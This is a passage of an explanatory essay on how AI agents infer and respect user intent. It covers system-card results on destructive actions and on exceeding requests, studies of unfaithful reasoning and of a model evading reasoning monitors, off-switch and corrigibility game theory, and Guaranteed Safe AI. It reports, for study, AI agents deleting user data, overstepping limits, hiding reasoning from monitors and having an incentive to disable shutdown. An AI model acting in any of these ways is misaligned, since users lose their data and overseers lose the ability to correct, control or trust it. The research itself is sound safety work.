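| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The overall improvement is large, and OpenAI had specifically trained its agents to undo their own work while protecting simulated user work. But GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first test and got worse on the second, so progress on one kind of carefulness didn't improve the other. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in more than 40% of the hard cases.

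OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.88. The two smaller models scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Some of the earlier models' carefulness came from those instructions, and training replaced most of their effect but perhaps not all of it.

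A model can also avoid overwriting anything by failing to complete the task. When OpenAI counted only tasks that the model completed correctly without overwriting the user's data, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. Another set of tests measured whether models ask for confirmation while operating a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general confirmations. GPT-5.2 Thinking, four releases earlier, had scored 1.00 and 0.94, so the scores were already high and haven't risen.

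Anthropic's figures give the view its best support. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the failure rate on one test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7.

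Results here also vary by test. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, even though failures on the destructive-action test had fallen by two thirds. Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic was fairly confident that the reckless behaviour it had seen came from attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not from hidden goals. If so, these models often understood what the user wanted done but misjudged which means she would accept.

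OpenAI's most recent figures show a similar trend to Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic tests. The developers ran these tests on their own products, and independent benchmarks may show something different, but the results as a whole give little reason to think that training has stopped helping.

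### Rare and costly errors

A model's average score can improve for years while a rare failure remains just as common. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains a trap, such as what looks like a folder but is a link to live files. A model that falls into every trap can still get 99.99% of its tasks right, and people comparing its replies may never see one of these failures. They may also judge the model's summary of its work without checking the disk. A model can therefore learn little about such traps from ordinary preference data.

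Developers can address this by collecting the traps and training on them, as OpenAI did with undoing changes. This works for the failures somebody has thought of. It seems unlikely that anyone had a test for 614 directory junctions inside an old test copy. The deletion of a user's whole profile folder in August involved Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any of the Claude models above. One case can't show how often that happens, but it does show that the problem remained despite low failure rates on the tests.

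The best of the figures is 0.8%. Developers presumably design such a test to provoke failures, so the rate in everyday use should be far lower. If one task in a thousand resembled the test, a model with that failure rate would destroy something in 8 tasks out of every million. Most users would accept that risk for themselves, but a service that ran ten million tasks a day would cause 80 such losses a day, some of them irreversible. And when an agent does face such a choice, if the possible loss is 1,000 times the bother of one question, acting without asking has an expected loss of 8, compared with 1 for asking.

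The test scores may also make the models look better than they are, because some models can recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its results for Astra, and adds that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The company calls alignment the main way to prevent misbehaviour, yet it also runs a separate monitoring system whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers.

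An enforced limit on outcomes, such as a ban on deleting existing files, works better against unforeseen traps because the person who writes it doesn't have to imagine how the agent might go wrong.

### When the model writes out its own plan

A supporter of training can reply that current models already produce a usable record, because they restate the task in words before they act. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to book a trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant lists what it will do, including a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000. The user had mentioned neither, and she can correct either in a few words. No engineer had to design a format for the list, and the model brought up details she might not have thought to specify.

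The restatement catches initial misreadings if she reads it, but holding the agent to the plan afterwards is harder. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on samples of internal coding work, some of the increases in misbehaviour involved ignoring users' limits on code changes, or starting to make changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of it was minor, and the more serious flags came to 0.01% for both models. But those limits were already in the text the model was working from, just as a restated plan would be.

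The reasoning that a model writes before answering, its chain of thought, is a fuller restatement. OpenAI found that monitoring systems that could read it were substantially better at working out what a model was doing than systems that had access only to its actions. But a model's reasoning can fail to show what influenced its answer. In one test on health questions, GPT-5.5 wrote warily about a patient's own diagnosis, often suggesting that it might be a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. Yet the patient's opinion made the model more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer. A person reading the reasoning would reasonably have concluded that the opinion had made no difference.

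Models' written reasoning may be getting less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, it evaded monitors that read the reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the researchers told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows that Astra can do this, not that it tends to. Users couldn't rely on the full reasoning in any case, because OpenAI shows them at most a summary.

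The London list would be more useful if the platform copied it into the record that OpenAI recommends. A payment program could then enforce the $4,000 limit, whatever the model had written in its reasoning. The preference for non-stop flights would probably go into the free-text field. A simple program couldn't enforce it there, so another model or a person would have to compare it with the booking.

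## The view that the system should keep several readings open

The plan for the London trip set out only one reading of the request. It would have looked the same whether the model was certain that the user wanted non-stop flights or only 60% sure. Some researchers think a system should keep several readings, with a probability for each, and treat whatever the user says or does as evidence about which one is right. The system could keep those probabilities in a record that the user can read, or only inside a model, so people on either side of the argument about written records can hold this view.

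### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a machine that researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the person's action, b is the machine's action, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. They act repeatedly, each seeing what the other does. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

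Because the person and the machine share the reward, the machine has reason to learn what she wants and she has reason to help it. This can change how she should act. In an example from the paper, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this might infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses only 0.02, and the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always do a task in the most efficient way will misread someone who is trying to teach it.

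Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the machine can play as well as possible while keeping only the current state of the world and its current probabilities for θ. It doesn't need the history of what the person did, so in principle those probabilities are a complete record of what the machine has learned about her intent.

The definition assumes that the person knows what she wants, which isn't true of the woman with the beach photos. It also includes only one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied robots that act for several people with different wishes, and warned that each person may gain by misleading the robot. For example, someone who slightly prefers a warm house might act as if she were freezing.

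### Clearing a table

Suppose a robot is clearing a table and finds a pile of papers that it is 90% sure are rubbish. Binning them is worth +2 if they are rubbish and −100 if they aren't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. If the robot acts on its best guess, the expected value is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−100) = −8.2.

If it asks first, at a cost of 1, and the owner answers correctly, the expected value is

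0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 0.8.

So the robot should ask. With these payoffs, it should leave the papers if the probability that they are rubbish is below 50%, ask if the probability is between 50% and 99%, and bin them if it is above 99%. This is the earlier rule for when to ask, with the extra option of doing nothing.

The probability changes as the robot observes its owner. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the old odds that the papers are rubbish by the probability of the new evidence if they are rubbish, divided by its probability if they aren't. Suppose she drops a used napkin on the pile, and people do this to 30% of the piles they mean to throw away but only 1% of those they mean to keep. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 270 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, and the robot bins the papers without asking. Suppose instead she picks up the top sheet, reads it and puts it back, and people do that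 with 5% of the piles they mean to throw away and 60% of those they mean to keep. The probability then drops to 43%, and the robot leaves the pile alone.

These results depend on the robot's model of how people behave. If this particular owner drops napkins on one in ten of the piles she wants to keep, the correct probability after the napkin is 96.4%, and the robot should have asked before throwing the papers away, even though it did the arithmetic correctly.

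### When a machine has a reason to accept correction

A machine that is certain of its goal can often score better by preventing people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when uncertainty about the goal removes this incentive. In their model, a robot is considering an action that has value U to a person, and only the person knows U. The robot can disable its off switch and act, which has an expected value of E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. If they always choose correctly, they allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

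For the papers, acting is worth −8.2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 1.8, or 0.8 after subtracting 1 for asking the question. Waiting is better because her decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. With no deduction for asking, if the robot is 99.9% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 1.90 and waiting 2.00, and at 100% the two are equal.

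If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, a robot can do worse by deferring to her than by ignoring her. A robot that is 99.9% sure does better by ignoring her if she gives the wrong answer more than about 5% of the time, and a robot that is certain does better by ignoring her if she is ever wrong. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

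They also derived a general formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions closely follow the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random.

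The robot may also have no reason to wait if it can find out what she wants in another way, because it could disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may not defer even to a perfectly rational person when the two see different things. For example, a robot that has read the papers might discount a "stop" from an owner who hasn't. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes building acceptance of shutdown directly into the robot's rewards, partly by penalising first moves that permanently remove later options.

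In the off-switch game, the robot defers only because deferring has the higher expected value, and an overconfident robot may not defer. Doubt about the user's wishes also does little to help a machine that is wrong about its surroundings, as the agent in the September deletion was.

### When corrections don't get through

A robot that is uncertain about the goal can still be impossible to correct if it has the wrong model of the person. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give the example of a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other. Shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds a block, then the robot adds the last one.

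Suppose she wants shape A, but the robot gives it a probability of only 30%. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she picks any block that fits her shape, without considering how it will interpret her choice. Someone who wants A would always start at the side, and someone who wants B would do so half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for A, Bayes' rule raises it to

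b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b),

which is 46% when b is 30%. The robot still considers B more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and completed B anyway. Whenever b is below one third, she can't get the shape she wants.

In the paper's solution, the robot treats her choice as a message. Someone who wanted B would put her block on top, because that would leave the robot in no doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. If she reasons this way too, the robot learns her goal from a single move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this method is optimal and quick to compute in games where the person loses nothing by sending such a signal.

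But the new robot also depends on an assumption about the person. Someone who wanted B and happened to start at the side, without meaning to signal anything, would now get A. Earlier researchers had raised this kind of concern. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome.

### A stated goal as evidence

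People can also leave things out when they write down a goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat a stated goal as evidence about the true goal, and interpret it based on the situations the person had in mind when writing it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her instructions don't cover it. A robot that takes them literally may drive straight through lava if that is the shortest route. Under inverse reward design, the robot instead compares possible true goals by how well they explain what Alice wrote:

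P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(βV).

V is how well the robot would serve the true goal by following the stated goal on the maps Alice had in mind, and β is how good she is at choosing instructions. Those maps had no lava, so a goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it explain her instructions equally well. The robot therefore has no evidence about whether lava is acceptable.

The robot must also plan cautiously, so it takes a sample of plausible goals and chooses a route that does well even under the worst of them. If it averaged over Alice's possible goals, it would behave exactly as if it were certain of the average, which might allow lava. In tests on simulated maps that were 5% lava, robots using the cautious method entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated goal literally. The method helped even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector.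 All the robots did worse when the stated goal relied on a program that classified terrain, because that program sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important part of the solution. They also noted that the method can't be expected to work unless at least one of the possible goals is reasonably close to the true one. For example, if the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those amounts probably can't express what Alice wants.

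Their argument also applies to written records. Suppose the woman with the full laptop approves her assistant's three-line record, which protects only pictures. The record is good evidence of what she wants done with her pictures, but poor evidence about the voice recordings of her grandmother in the same folder, because she wasn't thinking of them when she approved it. An assistant that treated the record as a full definition of her goal could delete the recordings without violating any of the three lines.

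### Combining words with movements

People often make requests that are ambiguous on their own but clear from what they are doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that uses both a person's words and their actions as evidence of what they want. In its main test, a person in a simulated maze wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and a robot can help by fetching keys or opening doors.

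For each gem, CLIPS computes a plan for the person and the robot together. It then estimates how likely she would be to move and speak as she did if she were following that plan, using a language model to estimate the probability of her words. CLIPS uses these estimates to update the probability of each gem, then picks the robot's actions with the lowest expected cost across all the gems.

In one problem, the person asked for a red key when there were three, and CLIPS chose the one that would get her to the gem she seemed to be heading for. When she asked for one red key but needed two, it fetched both. In another problem, she asked the robot to unlock a red door when there were two. CLIPS chose the door that led to two of the gems, so the robot's help would be useful whichever of those gems she wanted. Keeping several readings open can therefore improve what the system does even when it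 doesn't ask a question.

The researchers compared CLIPS with other methods on 30 problems and asked 100 people to judge the same kind of scene. One of those methods, the literal listener, used a language model to interpret the request without considering the person's goal.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
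| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CLIPS, movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Literal listener (better version) | – | 0.65 |

The first and third rows show that the person's movements added a lot to her words. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, did little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. The test also suited CLIPS, which had the rules of the maze and a complete list of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal becomes impractical when there are many, and that the system can't yet ask clarifying questions.

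### Helping to build an unknown house

The difficulty of planning grows faster than the number of possible goals. In a simple assistance game, a strategy for the person gives one action for each thing she might want, and a strategy for the assistant gives one response to each of her actions. With ten possible wishes and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the two play repeatedly, and gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. In the long run, these achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best pair of strategies. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different, are the same. These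 are worst-case results, and real tasks may have structure that makes planning easier.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used such structure in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. The assistant has to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier work. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

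A standard learning method failed at this task, and its best version built 7% of the house. The method had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time. Its early predictions were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block the person wants at each location, and another predicts her next action. A search procedure based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

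The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house with a simulated builder and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. In a second test with a more realistic simulated builder, it built 26% and saved about 65 actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% and saved about four actions.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of these two assistants, and with a human expert. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it treated the correction as evidence about the whole design, as it should under the theory, and removed other blocks like them.

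This doesn't show that assistance games are better than the preference training behind today's chatbots, because the comparison didn't include full preference training. The imitating assistant also learned from only nine sessions with the expert.

The experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how much the model of the person matters. They tried eight models. After ten minutes of building alone, real people had completed 80% of a house. A model that assumed people maximise their reward had completed 100%, and one that only imitated recorded players had completed 41%. The model the researchers chose, which combined imitation with planning, had completed 75%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst across the simulated builders, so the usual simplifying assumption that users are rational can make an assistant less helpful.

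AssistanceZero's prediction of the house is close to an explicit representation, since a program could display it as a blueprint with a probability for each block. But correcting the blueprint might not change what the assistant builds. The researchers found that after training, the assistant did equally well when they turned off the search and let another part of the network choose its moves directly, without using the blueprint.

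### Goals written in ordinary language

A system can't infer a goal that it hasn't considered. If a goal starts with a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the papers on the table are old bank statements that the owner wants shredded, but the robot considers only whether to keep them or throw them away. If she frowns at the papers and pushes them away, the robot becomes more confident that they belong in the bin, where anyone could find them.

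One response is to let the list of goals change. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method that stores possible goals as ordinary sentences. For each goal, a language model simulates a user who has it, and the system uses this to estimate how likely such a user would be to say what the real user said. The system then updates the probability of each goal, and adds or removes goals as the conversation continues. A language model may well generate shredding as a possibility, but it isn't guaranteed to.

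In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see the object they are building from different sides. For each design the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what she would do and compares this with what she did. This gives each design a probability, and these probabilities guide both the robot's movements and what it says to her.

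*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a whole conversation as an assistance game, with the possible intents written in ordinary language. The assistant decides whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would help. In the tests, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulated user, which is more realistic because an assistant's model of a real person will always be partly wrong.

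Goals in this form would make a more useful record than a single plan. A user could cross out a wrong reading or add a missing one, and the probabilities would show her where the system's interpretation was uncertain. But the probabilities would have to be accurate, and a model can identify the most likely reading but assign it the wrong probability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found this problem when it tested language models on invented scientific experiments. On a simple task, Google's Gemma-4-31B picked the right hypothesis without written reasoning but gave the hypotheses the wrong probabilities. When it reasoned in writing first, it got them exactly right. On a harder task, Gemini 2.5 Pro oversimplified the numbers when it only reasoned in text, but gave accurate probabilities when it could also run code. The researchers could calculate the correct answers to these tasks. For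 a real user, the system would also have to estimate how likely she is to say or do each thing, given what she wants. If an error there raised the estimated chance that the papers are rubbish from 90% to 99.5%, the robot would bin them without asking.

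## The view that intent should be written as a checkable specification

A system that keeps several readings open still has to choose one when it acts, and people can't tell from its probabilities whether the result is right. Advocates of specifications want people to settle the reading beforehand, in a form precise enough for a program to check. The clearest recent case for this comes from software, where Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that AI now writes code faster than people can review it, so the hard part has become stating what the code should do. Intent formalization means translating an informal request into checkable conditions.

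There is good evidence that producing code has become easier. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, from the British government research funder ARIA, mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. But the model was copying a toolkit that already existed. The leading examples of fully automated programming have started from either an existing program or a complete formal specification (Marron, 2026, *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*), and most users have neither.

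Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically write the first program. For a user who wanted the second, two lines settle the matter:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
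- Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

The result [1, 2, 3, 4] breaks the first line because 2 occurs twice in the original. But [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] both satisfy the two lines, which don't restrict the order of the result or repeats within it. A user who cares about order or repeats needs to add more lines.

### What each kind of specification guarantees

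The simplest specification is a test, which pairs an input with the right output, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] with [1, 3, 4]. Almost anyone can judge a test, but it covers only one input. A program that returned [1, 3, 4] for every list would pass. Tests are most useful for inputs on which plausible programs give different outputs. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped build, looks for such inputs and asks the user about them.

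A contract states a condition that must hold for every input, and a program can check it each time the code runs. In Marron's example, an agent reads a message saying that lunch was $45.50, works out half, and pays that amount to Tom. Before sending the money, the payment program checks that the amount is above zero and either within the user's spending limit or approved by her. This check doesn't depend on how the language model read the message. But it doesn't cover the arithmetic, so if the limit is $50 and the agent forgets to halve the bill, the $45.50 payment to Tom will still pass.

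*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that checking agents as they run is the most mature of the formal methods and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead, and an agent blocked from taking unsafe actions may not find a safe way to finish the task.

A proof can cover every possible input before the code runs at all. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, a programmer writes down what must be true when a piece of code starts and what must be true when it ends. A verifier then tries to prove that the code always leads from one to the other. Loops need an extra condition, called an invariant, that stays true on every round. Suppose a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The invariant is that after i rounds the total is i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both are zero. If it is true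 after i rounds, the next round adds i + 1, and

i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,

so it is still true. When the loop stops, i equals n and the total is n(n + 1)/2. The argument works for every n, even though nobody has run the program.

Such proofs used to take specialists a great deal of work, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to reduce that work greatly. The specification would then be the weak point. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a verifier will accept code that meets a specification too weak to capture the intended behaviour. In the extreme case, the specification is just "true", which every program satisfies.

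Some specialised languages are complete enough for a compiler to generate the program from the specification. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents read internet standards written in prose and specify their data formats in a language called 3D. A compiler then turns each specification into code that provably matches it. The system has handled 20 standard formats. The guarantee covers only the match between the code and the 3D specification, so if the agents misread a standard, the code will contain their mistake. 3D is also limited to data formats, so it can't express a request such as tidying someone's photos.

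### Judging a specification

Lahiri judges specifications by two properties. A specification is sound if it accepts right behaviour, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, showed how to measure both using only tests, before anyone has written the program. For each test, a tool checks that the specification accepts the right output. It then changes that output in several ways and counts how many of the changed versions the specification rejects:

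completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried.

For the two lines about duplicates, the right output is [1, 3, 4]. Suppose the tool tests the lines on [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3], [1, 3, 4, 7], [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4]. The lines reject the first three and accept the last two, so they catch 3 of the 5 wrong outputs and score 3/5. But if the user doesn't care about the order, [4, 3, 1] isn't wrong and the score is 3/4, so the tool can't compute the right score without knowing which details matter to her.

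GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, provided the best example of why such a measure is useful when it wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", their top mark, but it scored 0.6. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it accepts the right answer, [4, 5], and rejects [6]. But it also accepts [4] or [5] alone, and even an empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. A program that always returned an empty list could therefore be proved correct against it.

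The fix is to require an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. In Dafny, that means replacing `==>` with `<==>`.

Lahiri found the same kind of fault in two other specifications that the reviewers had rated strong. One was meant to describe the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so a million would satisfy it for most lists. In other cases the test was wrong. One test had the cube of 5 miscopied as 25, which made a correct specification look unsound. The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications, and its scores agreed with the reviewers' ratings for most of those. The method is promising, but it needs good tests, and random changes to an output may not resemble real program errors.

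A specification written by an AI model still needs this kind of checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when models translate plain language into formal rules, the rules usually have the right grammar but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a rule with the wrong meaning gives false assurance.

### Rules about what happens over time

A condition on the final result isn't enough for a robot, because the robot can hurt someone on the way. Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "at some moment from now on".

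Suppose a household robot must never hold a knife within a metre of a person, and must eventually deliver a tray. Let k mean that the robot is holding the knife, n that a person is within a metre of it, and d that it has delivered the tray. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the rule is

G ¬(k ∧ n) ∧ F d.

In words, the robot never holds the knife while a person is near, and the tray eventually arrives.

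A single video frame can prove that the robot has broken the knife rule, but no recording can prove that it has broken the tray rule, because it might still deliver the tray later. An engineer would therefore add a deadline to the tray rule, such as 300 seconds.

Whether the robot can obey the knife rule also depends on how people move, which it doesn't control. If someone walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second and it needs half a second to put the knife down, it must start when they are 1.75 metres away. Any proof that the robot will obey the rule has to assume a top speed for people, and a running child may exceed it. The rule also has gaps. A robot could obey it by throwing the knife aside when somebody approaches, or by carrying the knife on the tray if its software counts only what is in its gripper as "holding".

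*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands into temporal logic for a robot's planner. The paper notes that stable limits, such as a top speed or a boundary, are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. It adds that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if the robot is wrong about its surroundings. The fault in the September deletion was also a mistaken belief about the surroundings.

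### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend these methods from programs to everything an AI system does in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components, which can work without anyone understanding the AI system's internals. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the outputs meet the specification, or it puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

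The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. Plain-language rules that an AI system interprets are at level 2, and hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties, like the knife rule, are at level 3. In the paper's self-driving car example, the car has a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. The paper's household robot has to clean, fetch things and ensure that nobody comes to harm, but the paper states these requirements only in ordinary language.

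The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 37% over 10,000 steps, which a robot taking ten steps a second would complete in 17 minutes. Many errors in the model would do no harm, so the actual probability could be much higher, but the proof wouldn't establish that.

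Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could use a measurable proxy instead, but the proxy might stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimised for it.

Critics think these difficulties rule out strong guarantees for the threats that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

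Dickson also argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Social harms are at least as hard to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and a designer can't know in advance whose minds to include in the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

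Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann's main reply is that a model can be inexact as long as it errs on the side of caution. To rule out dangerous viruses, for instance, a program could block every virus with a protein that might get it into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body. The answer is reasonable for that one route to harm, but Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

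Ammann also suggests specifying the states a system must avoid and those it must reach, as the knife-and-tray rule does, and leaving aside the rest of what people want. A separate monitor would watch for departures from the model and switch to a more cautious backup system. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots because language is too open-ended, and recommends it for systems like power grids and supply chains.

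A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. The essay proposes containing such a system and limiting what it can communicate. People would accept an answer only with a proof that it was the only correct one, so the system could either give that answer or decline. This might work for some engineering problems, but few everyday requests have only one correct answer.

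The British programme that funds this research has since moved towards software. It had concentrated on controlling physical systems, but ARIA (2025) announced a wider scope that included verifying software and hardware. In May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme narrowed its focus to tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, not to the critics. Success in cybersecurity wouldn't show that anyone can specify physical or social harm.

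### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

A deeper objection applies even if the machine understands the written goal perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that include only some of what a person cares about. In its model, the state of the world s has L attributes, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with each attribute. The machine gets a goal that depends on fewer than L attributes, and it keeps increasing the goal's value as far as it can.

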